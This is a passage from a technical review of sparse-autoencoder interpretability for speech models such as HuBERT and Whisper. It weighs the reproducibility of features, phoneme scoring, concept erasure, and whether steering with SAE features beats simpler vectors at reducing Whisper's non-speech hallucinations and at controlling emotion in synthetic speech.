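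*AudioSAE* found its features for laughter and whispering by searching labelled recordings for any feature that could separate one label from everything else at some threshold, with an F1 score above 0.5. Its example for whispering, a feature in HuBERT's fourth layer, scored 0.6. If that feature's precision and recall were equal, it would miss 40% of the whispering, and 40% of its detections would be wrong. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the search covered thousands of features and many thresholds, and the paper describes no separate test set. No feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

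Averaged spectrograms also revealed features for speech boundaries. One feature in HuBERT's eleventh layer is active when speech begins and another when it ends. Such features have no obvious counterpart in a text model, whose input is already separated into words.

Automatic labelling with a captioning model worked for sound effects but not for phones. It produced useful labels such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but it labelled a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". The captioning model had been trained mainly on music and sound effects. Its input was also unusual, because the procedure joined a feature's active frames into two-second clips. If each "ba" lasts a fifth of a second, a clip contains ten in a row. Counting features by these labels would greatly undercount the phonetic ones.

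### Do two SAEs learn the same features?

If features reflect how a model organizes sound, a second SAE with a different random initialization (seed) should find them again. *AudioSAE* tests this by comparing when features are active. The score for a pair of features, one from each SAE, is the number of frames where both are active divided by the number where at least one is. A feature counts as matched if it scores above 0.5 with any feature in the other SAE. Two equally common features reach 0.5 when they share two-thirds of their active frames, while two unrelated features of average frequency would score about 0.004.

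According to the abstract, over 50% of features remain consistent across seeds. The shares below are the paper's counts divided by 6,144, the number of features.

| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two HuBERT seeds, on speech | 419 (6.8%) | 1,768 (28.8%) | 2,930 (47.7%) | 4,295 (69.9%) | 3,164 (51.5%) |
| Two HuBERT seeds, on music | 363 (5.9%) | 1,517 (24.7%) | 2,537 (41.3%) | 3,390 (55.2%) | 2,267 (36.9%) |
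| Two HuBERT seeds, on other sounds | 447 (7.3%) | 1,395 (22.7%) | 2,292 (37.3%) | 2,725 (44.4%) | 1,826 (29.7%) |
| HuBERT and Whisper, on speech | 50 (0.8%) | 95 (1.5%) | 65 (1.1%) | 125 (2.0%) | 180 (2.9%) |

Of the five layers, only layers 10 and 12 exceed 50% on speech, only layer 10 does on music, and none does on other sounds. The paper has no second seed for Whisper, so the claim is based only on HuBERT.

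Features that are never active on the test recordings could lower the agreement in early layers, because they can't match anything but still count towards the 6,144. Training may also have been too short. At layer 10, 82% of a finished SAE's features matched features from halfway through its training, but only 25% did at layer 1.

A third possibility is that early layers represent continuous properties, which an SAE can divide in many equally good ways. Suppose one SAE has features for pitches of 100–120 Hz and 120–140 Hz, while another has features for 110–130 Hz and 130–150 Hz. If pitches are evenly distributed, overlapping features share 10 Hz out of a combined 30 Hz and score 0.33, so none of them would match.

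The agreement between HuBERT and Whisper is much lower still, at 2.9% in the best layer. Timing could explain part of this. If a feature is active for two frames in HuBERT and its counterpart starts one frame later in Whisper, they share one frame out of three and don't match. The comparison also pairs layers with the same number, although the two models may do similar work at different depths. But seeds of the same model agree almost 18 times as often at layer 12, so timing alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The dictionaries seem to depend heavily on which speech model they come from, so it is risky to present HuBERT's features as those of speech models in general.

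Text models have a similar problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the language model Gemma-2-2B and matched their features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million activations. The share of features with a strict match was 2% at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction quality at these smaller sizes was close to that of the 500-million-activation SAE, so it is a poor guide to whether the features are reproducible.

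These percentages aren't comparable with those for HuBERT. Ghosh and colleagues compared the directions of features, whereas *AudioSAE* compares when features are active and allows several to share one match. The amounts of data also differ more than the frame counts suggest. *AudioSAE* used 500 million frames too, but only about 40% of them were speech, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a phone lasts five frames on average, its SAEs were trained on about 40 million phones.

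Ghosh and colleagues also summarize work on text suggesting that SAEs with different seeds can learn different features that span similar spaces. The same may be true of HuBERT's early layers. A low match rate would then mean that individual features are arbitrary, but the SAE could still have found real structure.

### What do the phoneme scores measure?

*AudioSAE* reports phoneme accuracies of 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT, both in layer 12. The researchers aligned recordings with their transcripts and labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme made up more than half of the feature's active frames. They counted a test frame as correct if at least one of its active features had the right label.

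This is a very lenient rule, because a frame has about 50 active features and nothing penalizes wrong labels. Suppose four labelled features are active, each is right half the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.5^4 = 0.94$$

Features that are wrong half the time could therefore produce a score above 0.92. Even if the labels were random, at least one would be right in 41% of frames, assuming 39 equally common phonemes and 20 labelled features active in each frame.

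The real errors are probably not independent, since features that respond to [m] are likely to respond to [n] too, which would lower the score. The figures still aren't enough to tell how selective the features are. A stricter test would predict one phoneme per frame by a vote among the active features, and repeat this on ordinary neurons and on an SAE for an untrained network.

### Erasing a vowel

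Selectivity also matters for removing a concept. If one feature represented the vowel in the letter name "A", deleting that feature alone should make the vowel unrecognizable. The researchers tested this with recordings of five speakers pronouncing letters. They ranked HuBERT's features by how well each separates one vowel from the others, deleted them in that order, and trained a new classifier after each deletion.

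It took 1,152 deletions, about 19% of the dictionary, to erase "A" almost completely. The other vowels remained recognizable until more than 27% of the features were gone, so the features are at least partly specific to "A". (The abstract gives 19–27% as the share needed to erase a concept, but in the main text the 27% refers to damage to the other vowels.)

| Task | Features needed | Share of dictionary |
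|---|---|---|
| Recognise one vowel | 1–2 | under 0.1% |
| Erase one vowel, classifier with a penalty on large weights | 160–400 | 3–7% |
| Erase "A", classifier without the penalty | 1,152 | 19% |
| Recognise gender, or clean versus noisy speech | about 10–150 | 0.2–2% |
| Erase accent | about 2,000 | 33% |

Recognition needs very few features, while erasure needs hundreds or thousands. The recognition test for vowels used layer 9 and the erasure test used layer 12, but the difference in layer is unlikely to explain such a large gap. One or two of the original dimensions of HuBERT's activations were also enough to recognise a vowel, so we can learn little about the SAE from the recognition result.

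In text models, by contrast, removing a concept such as gender or occupation takes only tens of features, according to work that *AudioSAE* cites. *AudioSAE* attributes the difference to redundancy and to the distributed nature of phonetic information, though there are several other possible explanations.

The test accounts for part of the gap. A classifier without a penalty on its weights can use any remaining trace of the vowel. Adding a standard penalty reduced the number of deletions to between 160 and 400. The researchers prefer the test without a penalty, because a penalty can hide information that is still there. But they acknowledge that this version was numerically unstable, since there were more features than training recordings.

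The common tests for text are more lenient. Ghosh and colleagues describe three, which check whether deleting features removes a misleading correlation, mainly affects one class, or suppresses a model's knowledge of a topic. None requires a newly trained classifier to fail, so a text concept that takes tens of deletions to remove under these tests might take many more under the rule used for vowels.

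Redundant cues would also raise the number of deletions needed. Suppose the average strength of each of 400 features differs by only 0.2 standard deviations between recordings with and without a particular vowel. If the features are independent, a classifier that combines them separates the two groups by $0.2 \times \sqrt{400} = 4$ standard deviations and is right about 98% of the time. Deleting the best detector of the vowel would hardly change this. The number of deletions therefore depends mostly on how many weakly related features there are, as it would in text, so a dictionary can contain an excellent "A" detector and still require a thousand deletions.

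A spoken concept lasts for many frames. When *AudioSAE* analyzes whole recordings, it keeps each feature's highest activation across all frames. A one-second recording has 50 frames with about 50 active features each, so up to 2,500 different features could be active in it. If the vowel test worked this way, its classifier could use far more features than one tested on a single text token.

Dictionary size is a less likely explanation. Text SAEs usually have larger dictionaries, and larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several, which should increase the number of deletions rather than reduce it. A small dictionary could still increase the number if it forces unrelated sounds to share features.

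The accent classifier may also have learned to recognize individual speakers. The recordings come from VCTK, which has only about 110 speakers, and the paper doesn't mention using different speakers for training and testing. If the classifier relied on speaker identity, the researchers would have to delete most of the information about the voice as well.

The best evidence that speech really is more distributed comes from a method that doesn't use SAEs. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) studied language models that accept both audio and text. For each kind of input, the researchers kept a small share of the model's components and replaced the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting input. With equal shares kept, the models generally reproduced less of their original behaviour on audio than on text. This test applies the same criterion to both modalities in the same model, unlike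 the comparison of SAEs. But such models are usually built on top of a text model, so audio may be more distributed because they learned it later.

### Concentrated and spread-out features

In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained SAEs on seven audio encoders. In CLAP, which is trained to match sounds with written descriptions, the evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight features on average. In speech encoders, it was spread over broader sets of features, which were also more polysemantic. This difference suggests that sound alone does not cause the spread.

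Both kinds of model receive sound, so the difference must come from something else, likely CLAP's training. That training rewards a model for representing whatever people would mention in a caption, which is close to what labels such as "dog barking" describe. A speech encoder's training does not similarly reward devoting a few features to a label. The choice of labels could matter too. A fairer comparison would include phone labels, for which speech encoders might have the more concentrated features.

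Batra and colleagues also tested the encoders on distorted audio. The small Whisper model's activations kept roughly the same direction, but the sparse features its classifier used became inactive, and its score fell more than any other model's. A feature identified on clean recordings may therefore be of little use on noisy ones.

SAEs represent some properties in fewer dimensions than the original activations do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) trained top-k SAEs on four audio models, including HuBERT and WavLM, using recordings of 20 professional singers. A linear model needed fewer dimensions to predict voice attributes such as pitch and loudness from the SAE features than from the original activations, and fewer still as the SAE was made sparser. Mariotte and colleagues note that this is expected because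 the same information has to fit into fewer active features.

### Does the speaker separate from the words?

The speaker and phone subspaces of many speech models are nearly orthogonal. Even so, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* that sparsity alone doesn't make an SAE learn separate features for the speaker and the phones in WavLM or in SPEAR, another self-supervised speech model.

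They therefore divided the features into a linguistic group and a group for speaker, emotion and prosody. During training, classifiers rewarded each group for keeping its own information. They also trained the SAE to make a second set of classifiers, called adversaries, fail to recover that information from the other group. The table shows results for SPEAR on 251 speakers, measured with new probes.

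| Training | Phone errors from linguistic group | Speakers identified from linguistic group | Phone errors from speaker group |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all adversaries | 10.0% | 6.2% | 99.6% |
| Without the speaker adversary | 4.6% | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Without the phone adversary | 11.0% | 1.6% | 47.8% |
| Without any adversary | 4.5% | 99.8% | 66.6% |

Without adversaries, a probe could identify nearly every speaker from the features meant for language. Removing this speaker information more than doubled the phone errors. By contrast, removing the speaker subspace from recurrent speech models had almost no effect on phone errors. The models and data differ, but this suggests that an SAE doesn't automatically learn separate features from orthogonal subspaces. It can learn a feature for "[m] in a low voice", because such combinations also reconstruct the activations well.

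The two groups had separate effects. Guta and colleagues took 250 pairs of recordings and replaced the speaker group of one recording with that of the other. A classifier then identified the new speaker in 98% of cases, while 99.6% of phone predictions stayed the same. The separation was less complete on more natural speech from podcasts. In WavLM, the linguistic group retained little information about pitch (a correlation of 0.08) but much more about loudness (0.80), perhaps because vowels are usually louder than consonants.

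Results on gender appear to conflict. In *AudioSAE*, about 10 to 150 features were enough to classify gender. In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) left gender out of their search for features because even human annotators found it hard to label. They studied TitaNet, which turns a few seconds of speech into a vector of 192 numbers describing the speaker. Their data were customer-service calls from about 29,000 speakers.

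In a dictionary of 200 features, one detected Spanish with 99.2% precision and 95.5% recall. Most of its false alarms seemed to be native Spanish speakers speaking English, so it may detect an accent more than a language. With 300 features, it split into one feature for Spanish-speaking men and another for Spanish-speaking women, so gender was represented in combination with language. There was no feature for English, which made up most of the training data and seems to have served as the default.

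Neural audio codecs, which compress sound into discrete codes and turn the codes back into sound, allow a more direct test. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) picked the 30 features most associated with each gender in five codecs and changed their strengths. When they shifted female voices toward male, a classifier's estimated probability that the speaker was female fell close to zero in every codec. Shifting male voices toward female worked well in three of the five. Changing random features had a much smaller effect. Age and accent changed less consistently than gender. The changes also tended to make the speech harder to transcribe and lower its estimated quality, so the chosen features probably carry information about more than gender.

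These results are compatible. A few dozen features are enough to identify gender and to change it, but none of the studies has isolated a single feature for gender or changed gender without affecting the rest of the speech.

### Features for continuous properties

Pitch, loudness and speaking rate vary continuously, unlike language and laughter, which are either present or absent. An SAE could represent pitch with one feature that grows stronger as pitch rises, or with many features that each cover a narrow range. Pluth and colleagues looked for features of the second kind but found no obvious ones. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used linear probes to map the features of three audio compression models to 66 steps of pitch and 20 steps of loudness. The researchers chose these steps, so the mapping doesn't show how the SAE divides pitch.

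In an earlier paper with the same main title, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish American from British accents using either only which features were active or only how strong the active ones were. In the codec DAC, which mainly captures acoustic detail, the strengths worked better. In SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, which were trained partly to imitate HuBERT and WavLM, the identities of the active features worked much better. With one SAE setting, F1 for these two codecs was 24 to 39 points lower than with the original representation when the classifiers used only strengths, and 7 to 8 points lower when they used only identities.

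A label such as "British accent" describes when a feature is active, so a list of active features will miss any information carried by how strongly they activate. The usual practice of naming a feature from its strongest examples may therefore suit models with phonetic representations better than models that mainly capture acoustic detail.

### The same method on images

The best counterpart in vision is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, in which Kim, Kim and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on three vision transformers and annotated about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. Features in early layers responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. One middle-layer feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

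Speech SAEs show a similar progression, though the evidence is more limited. Mariotte and colleagues found that in HuBERT and WavLM, pitch was among the best-predicted attributes in the early layers they tested, and formants were among the best-predicted in the last layer. This agrees with the layer curves from probes, but the study tested only two layers per model and used only sung recordings.

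Kim and colleagues also ran a blind test in which people saw a mix of sparse features and ordinary neurons and rated how interpretable each one was. Both the researchers and 16 participants from outside the field rated features higher than neurons in every layer. Interpretability was lowest in the middle layers, where features often responded to abstract things such as the space between two objects. Ratings improved when the display marked the patch that activated the feature most, just as cutting a clip around the active frame helps a listener.

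Some features depended on how the model divides up its input. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell entirely within one image patch. The equivalent in speech would be a feature that detects the burst of a [t] unless it falls across two frames. Shifting a recording by a few milliseconds would be an easy way to test for this, but the speech studies don't report such a test.

No one has annotated speech features on this scale either. Playing ten two-second clips for each of 6,600 features would take about 37 hours per listener, without replays. This is slower than looking at pictures, but a small team could do it, and including ordinary neurons would show whether sparse features improve on them as much in speech as in vision.

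## Do sparse features outperform simpler methods on speech?

Training an SAE on a speech model takes hundreds of millions of frames, and someone must then work out what its features respond to. A linear probe or a difference between two averages needs only some labelled recordings. The SAE is worth the extra work if it finds things that simpler methods miss or does the same job better, but research on text models gives reasons to doubt both.

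### Doubts from text models

*AudioSAE* describes the evidence on the usefulness of SAE features as mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that these features had no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks, while other groups reported gains from using them to choose training data and detect AI-written text.

A more basic worry is whether the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but missed most of the features. Top-k SAEs recovered 43% of them, while the other three types recovered only 7–9%, nearly all very common ones. *AudioSAE* uses one of those three, batch top-k.

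Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked whether SAEs on Gemma-2-2B beat versions in which one part stays at or near random values:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary vectors are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights are random, so what each feature responds to is mostly arbitrary. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary vectors.
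- Soft-frozen decoder: the dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Batch top-k SAE, layer 12 | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

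Guessing would score 0.50 on the probing task. The editing task tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability with automatic descriptions, much as OpenAI did for GPT-2's neurons. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and soft-frozen ones scored 0.87 to 0.88.

However, the baselines are less random than they sound. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some direction at right angles to that point. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, so 0.6 would be a strong match. The interpretability test also depends only on when each feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder. When the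 encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across layers, models and SAE types, trained SAEs are significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

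That critique still matters for speech. If a partly random dictionary can produce features with clean descriptions, a clean description is weak evidence that the dictionary learned a feature of the model.

SAEs could also be useful without beating probes, because a probe can only find what someone has labelled. Sadov probably wouldn't have trained a probe for pauses where a comma belongs. This is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration, but this advantage disappears when researchers use labels to choose the features, as they did in all the steering experiments below.

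### Have researchers run these checks on speech?

None of the speech studies covered here trains a frozen SAE as a baseline. *AudioSAE* uses a weaker control: random features from a fully trained dictionary. The top-ranked features reach high classification accuracy sooner than the random ones, which shows that the ranking works but leaves open whether the dictionary had to be trained.

Frozen baselines might do especially well on speech. Neighbouring frames are similar, and frames of the same phone tend to cluster, so even a random encoder could produce a feature whose top clips all contain [s]. Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its neurons for much the same reason. The control would also be practical, since training a frozen SAE takes about as much compute as training the original.

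Korznikov and colleagues ran a small version of this test on vision. They compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on four layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, by looking at the pictures that activate each feature. Some trained features were clearer in two of the layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They didn't score this comparison, so the results can't be compared with the figures for text.

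*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, a June 2026 study that shares several authors with *AudioSAE*, compares sparse features with linear probes on speech. It trained classifiers to predict which non-speech clips Whisper would treat as speech. The scores below are the probability, averaged over encoder layers, that a classifier ranks a random clip Whisper gets wrong above a random one Whisper gets right.

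| | Original activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The SAE is slightly worse on one model and slightly better on the other, which fits what Kantamneni and colleagues found for text. It concentrates the information, since 50 to 100 features give nearly full accuracy, but sparsity alone would produce some of this concentration, as it would for the singers' voice attributes.

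Sparsity may not be essential for interpretable speaker representations. In *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for how interpretable the individual dimensions of a speaker embedding are. They trained many models with three types of sparse autoencoder (SPINE, DINE and top-k) and found that encouraging orthogonality, which keeps dimensions from overlapping, worked about as well as encouraging sparsity.

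The benchmark could also help standardise evaluation. Saget and colleagues recommend MI-DCI, which uses labels to score disentanglement, roughly how far each dimension tracks one attribute instead of several. They chose it because it agreed with a measure tied to a specific task. It would be natural to run the same benchmark on frozen SAEs, since a measure that scores them the same as trained ones would have the problem Korznikov and colleagues describe.

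### Predicting a layer without explaining it

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, while a transcoder tries to describe what a layer does to them. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but is trained to match the layer's output instead of its input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents transcoders as a step towards tracing whole circuits, since an SAE shows what a model represents but not how it gets from one representation to the next. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses transcoders for causal tests in text models, changing the strength of one feature and adding the resulting difference to the layer's output.

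Batra and colleagues trained transcoders on audio encoders to predict each layer's activations from those of the layer before. The best transcoder explained 99.8% of the variance. But in the small Whisper model, no route from features in one layer to features in the next was specific to a single class of sound. Across all the layer transitions they audited, the correlation between variance explained and monosemanticity was only 0.123, so either measure accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

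The high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the transcoder has learned what the layer computes. A transformer layer adds an update to its input, so neighbouring layers are often very similar. If the update accounts for 1% of the variance in the next layer, copying the input would give an $R^2$ of 0.99. A fairer score would measure how well the transcoder predicts the update alone.

The finding about routes depends on the choice of labels, as does the audit's comparison of CLAP with speech encoders. But the audit does support one of the doubts raised in work on text models, that a sparse model can reproduce activations almost perfectly without being easy to interpret.

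The distorted audio that made Whisper small's sparse features inactive would probably have affected a linear probe less, because the probe's score changes gradually with the activation. A sparse feature can drop to zero when its strength falls below the cutoff or when noise makes other features stronger.

### Steering Whisper away from non-speech

Steering tests SAEs on the more practical task of stopping Whisper from producing text for recordings without speech. These errors also affect other systems, because developers trained recognisers such as Distil-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026).

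*AudioSAE* compares two ways of reducing false speech detections in Whisper small. Both start from non-speech clips, split by whether Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is below 0.5. Clips below that threshold count as false detections.

- Plain vector: take the difference between the average activations of the two groups, scale it to length 1, and use it to shift every frame.
- Sparse features: train a linear classifier on the SAE features to separate the groups, pick the features with the largest weights, and raise or lower each one by a fixed amount $\alpha$.

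These methods are more alike than they sound. Let $s$ be the list of changes to the features, with 1 or −1 for the chosen ones and 0 for the rest. Because the SAE's decoder is linear,

$$W_{\text{dec}}(z + \alpha s) + b_{\text{dec}} = \hat h + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}\, s$$

The last term is the same for every frame, so steering with sparse features also adds a fixed vector, but it finds that vector differently and adds it to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the original activation $h$. Comparing the two methods therefore requires testing which procedure finds the better vector and what effect the reconstruction has on its own.

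The first three columns of numbers show the share of non-speech clips with a false detection, and the last shows errors on clean English audiobooks.

| | MUSAN (noise) | FSD50K (sound events) | WHAM | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Whisper | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 5.1% |
| SAE inserted, nothing steered | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 5.2% |
| Plain vector, strength 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5.3% |
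| 10 features, strength 3 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 5.4% |
| 100 features, strength 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 5.5% |
| 100 features, strength 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 98.4% |

The paper's main result is that steering 100 features at strength 1 reduces false detections by about 70%, from an average of 0.37 to 0.11. The plain vector reduces them to 0.22. At strength 3, steering 100 features removes nearly all false detections but leaves Whisper unable to transcribe speech.

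The comparison doesn't match the two methods in strength. *AudioSAE* tried the plain vector at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 3. On WHAM, false detections fell from 0.47 to 0.44 to 0.32, while the word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.3%. False detections were still falling at the highest strength tried, so the vector's best setting may be well above 3. The same strength value can also shift the activation by different amounts in the two methods. If the SAE's dictionary vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular, moving 100 of them by 1 would shift the activation by $\sqrt{100} = 10$, compared with 3 for the plain vector.

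The SAE was also tuned more extensively, over 36 combinations of strength, number of features and source dataset, compared with nine for the plain vector. The best settings were picked on the same three collections used to report the results, which favours the method with more settings to choose from.

When the two methods add about the same number of transcription errors, their results are close. Steering 10 features at strength 3 performs almost the same as the plain vector on MUSAN and FSD50K. It does better on WHAM, but inserting the SAE without steering had already reduced false detections there from 0.51 to 0.36. Steering then reduced them by another 0.12, while the plain vector reduced them by 0.19 from the unmodified model's 0.51. *AudioSAE* notes that the effect of inserting the SAE needs further study. These results therefore don't establish that sparse features steer Whisper better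 than a plain vector.

### A better-matched comparison

The June 2026 study fixes several of these problems. It tuned both methods with the same kind of search on 61,896 non-speech clips and tested them on 26,963 others. The plain vector's strength could be raised for as long as it remained useful, and the search gave a strength of 8 for Whisper small. The study also used a stricter test, which counts a clip as a hallucination if either of Whisper's two internal checks would let the transcript through. Unmodified Whisper fails this test far more often.

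| | Hallucinations on non-speech | English word errors | Chinese character errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unmodified | 72.6% | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Small, plain vector in last layer | 65.6% | 3.5% | 33.0% |
| Small, plain vectors in three layers | 40.6% | 5.0% | 39.7% |
| Small, 25 features in last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| Large-v3, unmodified | 86.9% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| Large-v3, plain vector in last layer | 82.4% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
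| Large-v3, 10 features in last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 39.3% |

(The English figures are for LibriSpeech's clean test set and the Chinese ones for AISHELL-1.)

The best evidence that sparse features can outperform a simpler method on English speech comes from Whisper large-v3. The plain vector nearly doubled the word error rate and barely reduced hallucinations, while ten sparse features removed about two-thirds of the hallucinations and raised the word error rate by 0.3 points. A difference in how strongly the two methods were applied is unlikely to explain this, because the plain vector already damaged English transcription more.

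But steering makes Chinese transcription much worse. Whisper small with 25 steered features gets nearly every Chinese character wrong, and errors in large-v3 almost quadruple. The study suggests that the SAE wasn't trained on Chinese speech, so its reconstruction distorts the information Whisper uses to transcribe Mandarin. Even inserting the SAE into large-v3 without steering raised the Chinese error rate to 21.1%, averaged over layers. If reconstruction is part of the problem, adding the steering vector $\alpha W_{\text{dec}}\, s$ directly to the original activations might help, because it skips the reconstruction. The study didn't test this.

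The study also leaves open whether the sparse features steered better because of the SAE or because of how they were selected. They were selected using a classifier trained to separate the two groups of clips, while the plain vector was a difference of averages. Unlike a difference of averages, a classifier can ignore directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. The same kind of classifier had already been trained on the original activations, so its weights could have been tested as a third steering vector. If that vector had worked as well as the sparse features, the SAE would not have improved steering.

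Other simple methods do better than the plain vector. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, large-v3 hallucinated on 96.0% of clips. Calm-Whisper, a method that targets attention heads in the decoder, reduced this to 24.1% by switching off a few heads, with a word error rate of 3.6%. Steering sparse features in one layer gave 30.7% hallucinations and 2.4% word errors, and steering them in two layers gave 19.9% and 3.7%. Fine-tuning the selected heads beat all of these, with 15.5% hallucinations and 2.2% word errors. Calm-Whisper chose its heads using the same collection, which probably makes its results look better than they are. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also intervenes in the decoder, on the grounds that the decoder can assign high probability to fluent text even when the audio shows little sign of speech.

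Neither SAE study tests the even simpler option of running a separate speech detector first and discarding recordings without speech. *AudioSAE* could also have adjusted the 0.5 threshold, since its measure of false detections depends entirely on that number.

### Steering emotion in synthetic speech

The comparison is closer in text-to-speech. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a top-k SAE with 4,096 features on IndexTTS2, a system that generates speech token by token. They generated the same sentences in the same voices with and without an emotion, then chose the six features whose presence in a sentence depended most on the emotion.

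They compared these with a difference-of-averages vector and with six random features from the same SAE. The first three columns show how similar the speech was to real emotional speech, as measured by another neural network. The last column shows how 20 listeners rated the emotion, from 0 to 5.

| | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six chosen features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 |
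| Difference of averages | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 |
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 |

The chosen features beat the plain vector by 0.002 to 0.006 in similarity and 0.12 points in the ratings. Without margins of error, differences this small are best treated as a tie. Listeners rated both methods clearly above random features, so the choice of direction matters. The automatic measure separates the methods from random features less clearly. For removing sadness from speech, random features scored 0.939, above the plain vector's 0.933 and almost level with the chosen features' 0.941.

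How one selects the features matters more than whether one uses an SAE. When Du and colleagues selected features by how strongly they activate, the similarity for anger fell to 0.822, below that of the random features. They also trained a larger SAE with 10,240 features, which reconstructed the activations better but split emotion over more features, making them harder to interpret. This is further evidence that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether features are useful.

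Sparse features did have a lower word error rate than the plain vector under strong steering (0.57% versus 2.86%). But Du and colleagues don't report how much emotion each method produced at that setting, so the plain vector may have caused more errors only because it steered more strongly. The comparison also used a weak version of plain-vector steering. In similar systems, clamping a plain direction to a target avoided most of the damage that repeated addition caused to speaking-rate control, and nobody seems to have compared sparse features with a clamped vector.

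### The missing experiment

Two of the doubts about sparse features in text models carry over to speech fairly well. SAE features give little or no advantage in classification, and accurate reconstruction or prediction doesn't make features interpretable. The doubt about steering carries over less clearly, since sparse features beat a tuned plain vector by a wide margin on English in Whisper but roughly tied with one on emotion. No one has tested whether a trained dictionary for speech is any better than a partly random one.

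One experiment on Whisper could settle much of this. It would compare steering vectors from five sources: a difference of averages, the weights of a classifier on the original activations, features chosen from a trained SAE, features chosen in the same way from frozen SAEs, and random features. Researchers would add every vector directly to the original activations, so that the SAE's reconstruction doesn't affect the comparison. They would increase each vector's strength until English word errors rose by, say, half a point, and then compare hallucinations at those strengths.

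*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* measured errors on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds without speech. A similar test could check the text that Whisper writes instead of its internal confidence. Adding Chinese and noisy English would show whether a vector works outside the conditions in which researchers found it. If the classifier's weights worked as well as the trained SAE, steering Whisper would not require a dictionary. If the weights did worse but a frozen SAE matched the trained one, the benefit would come from having many directions to choose from, not from discovering the features that Whisper uses.

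## Do the differences come from sound or from how models are built and trained?

A difference between a speech model and a text model is evidence about sound only if the two share an architecture and a training objective, and if the analysis divides their inputs into comparable units. HuBERT and BERT meet these conditions only partly. The base versions both have 12 transformer layers and learn to predict labels for hidden parts of the input, but BERT predicts words or pieces of words, while HuBERT predicts which cluster of sounds each hidden part belongs to. Their input units and first layers also differ.

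Nobody seems to have trained one architecture with one objective on speech, images and text. The metamer study came close for speech and images by using the ResNet50 design for both. For speech and text, the closest comparisons use a single model that accepts both.

### The same question, spoken and written

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four such models the same questions as text and as speech, and all four did worse on speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 70.2% on general knowledge and from 72.7% to 59.9% on reasoning puzzles. Much of the drop on reasoning puzzles comes from those about who is lying in a chain of statements, where accuracy in a separate run was 89.6% for text and 52.0% for speech. There was no gap on navigation puzzles.

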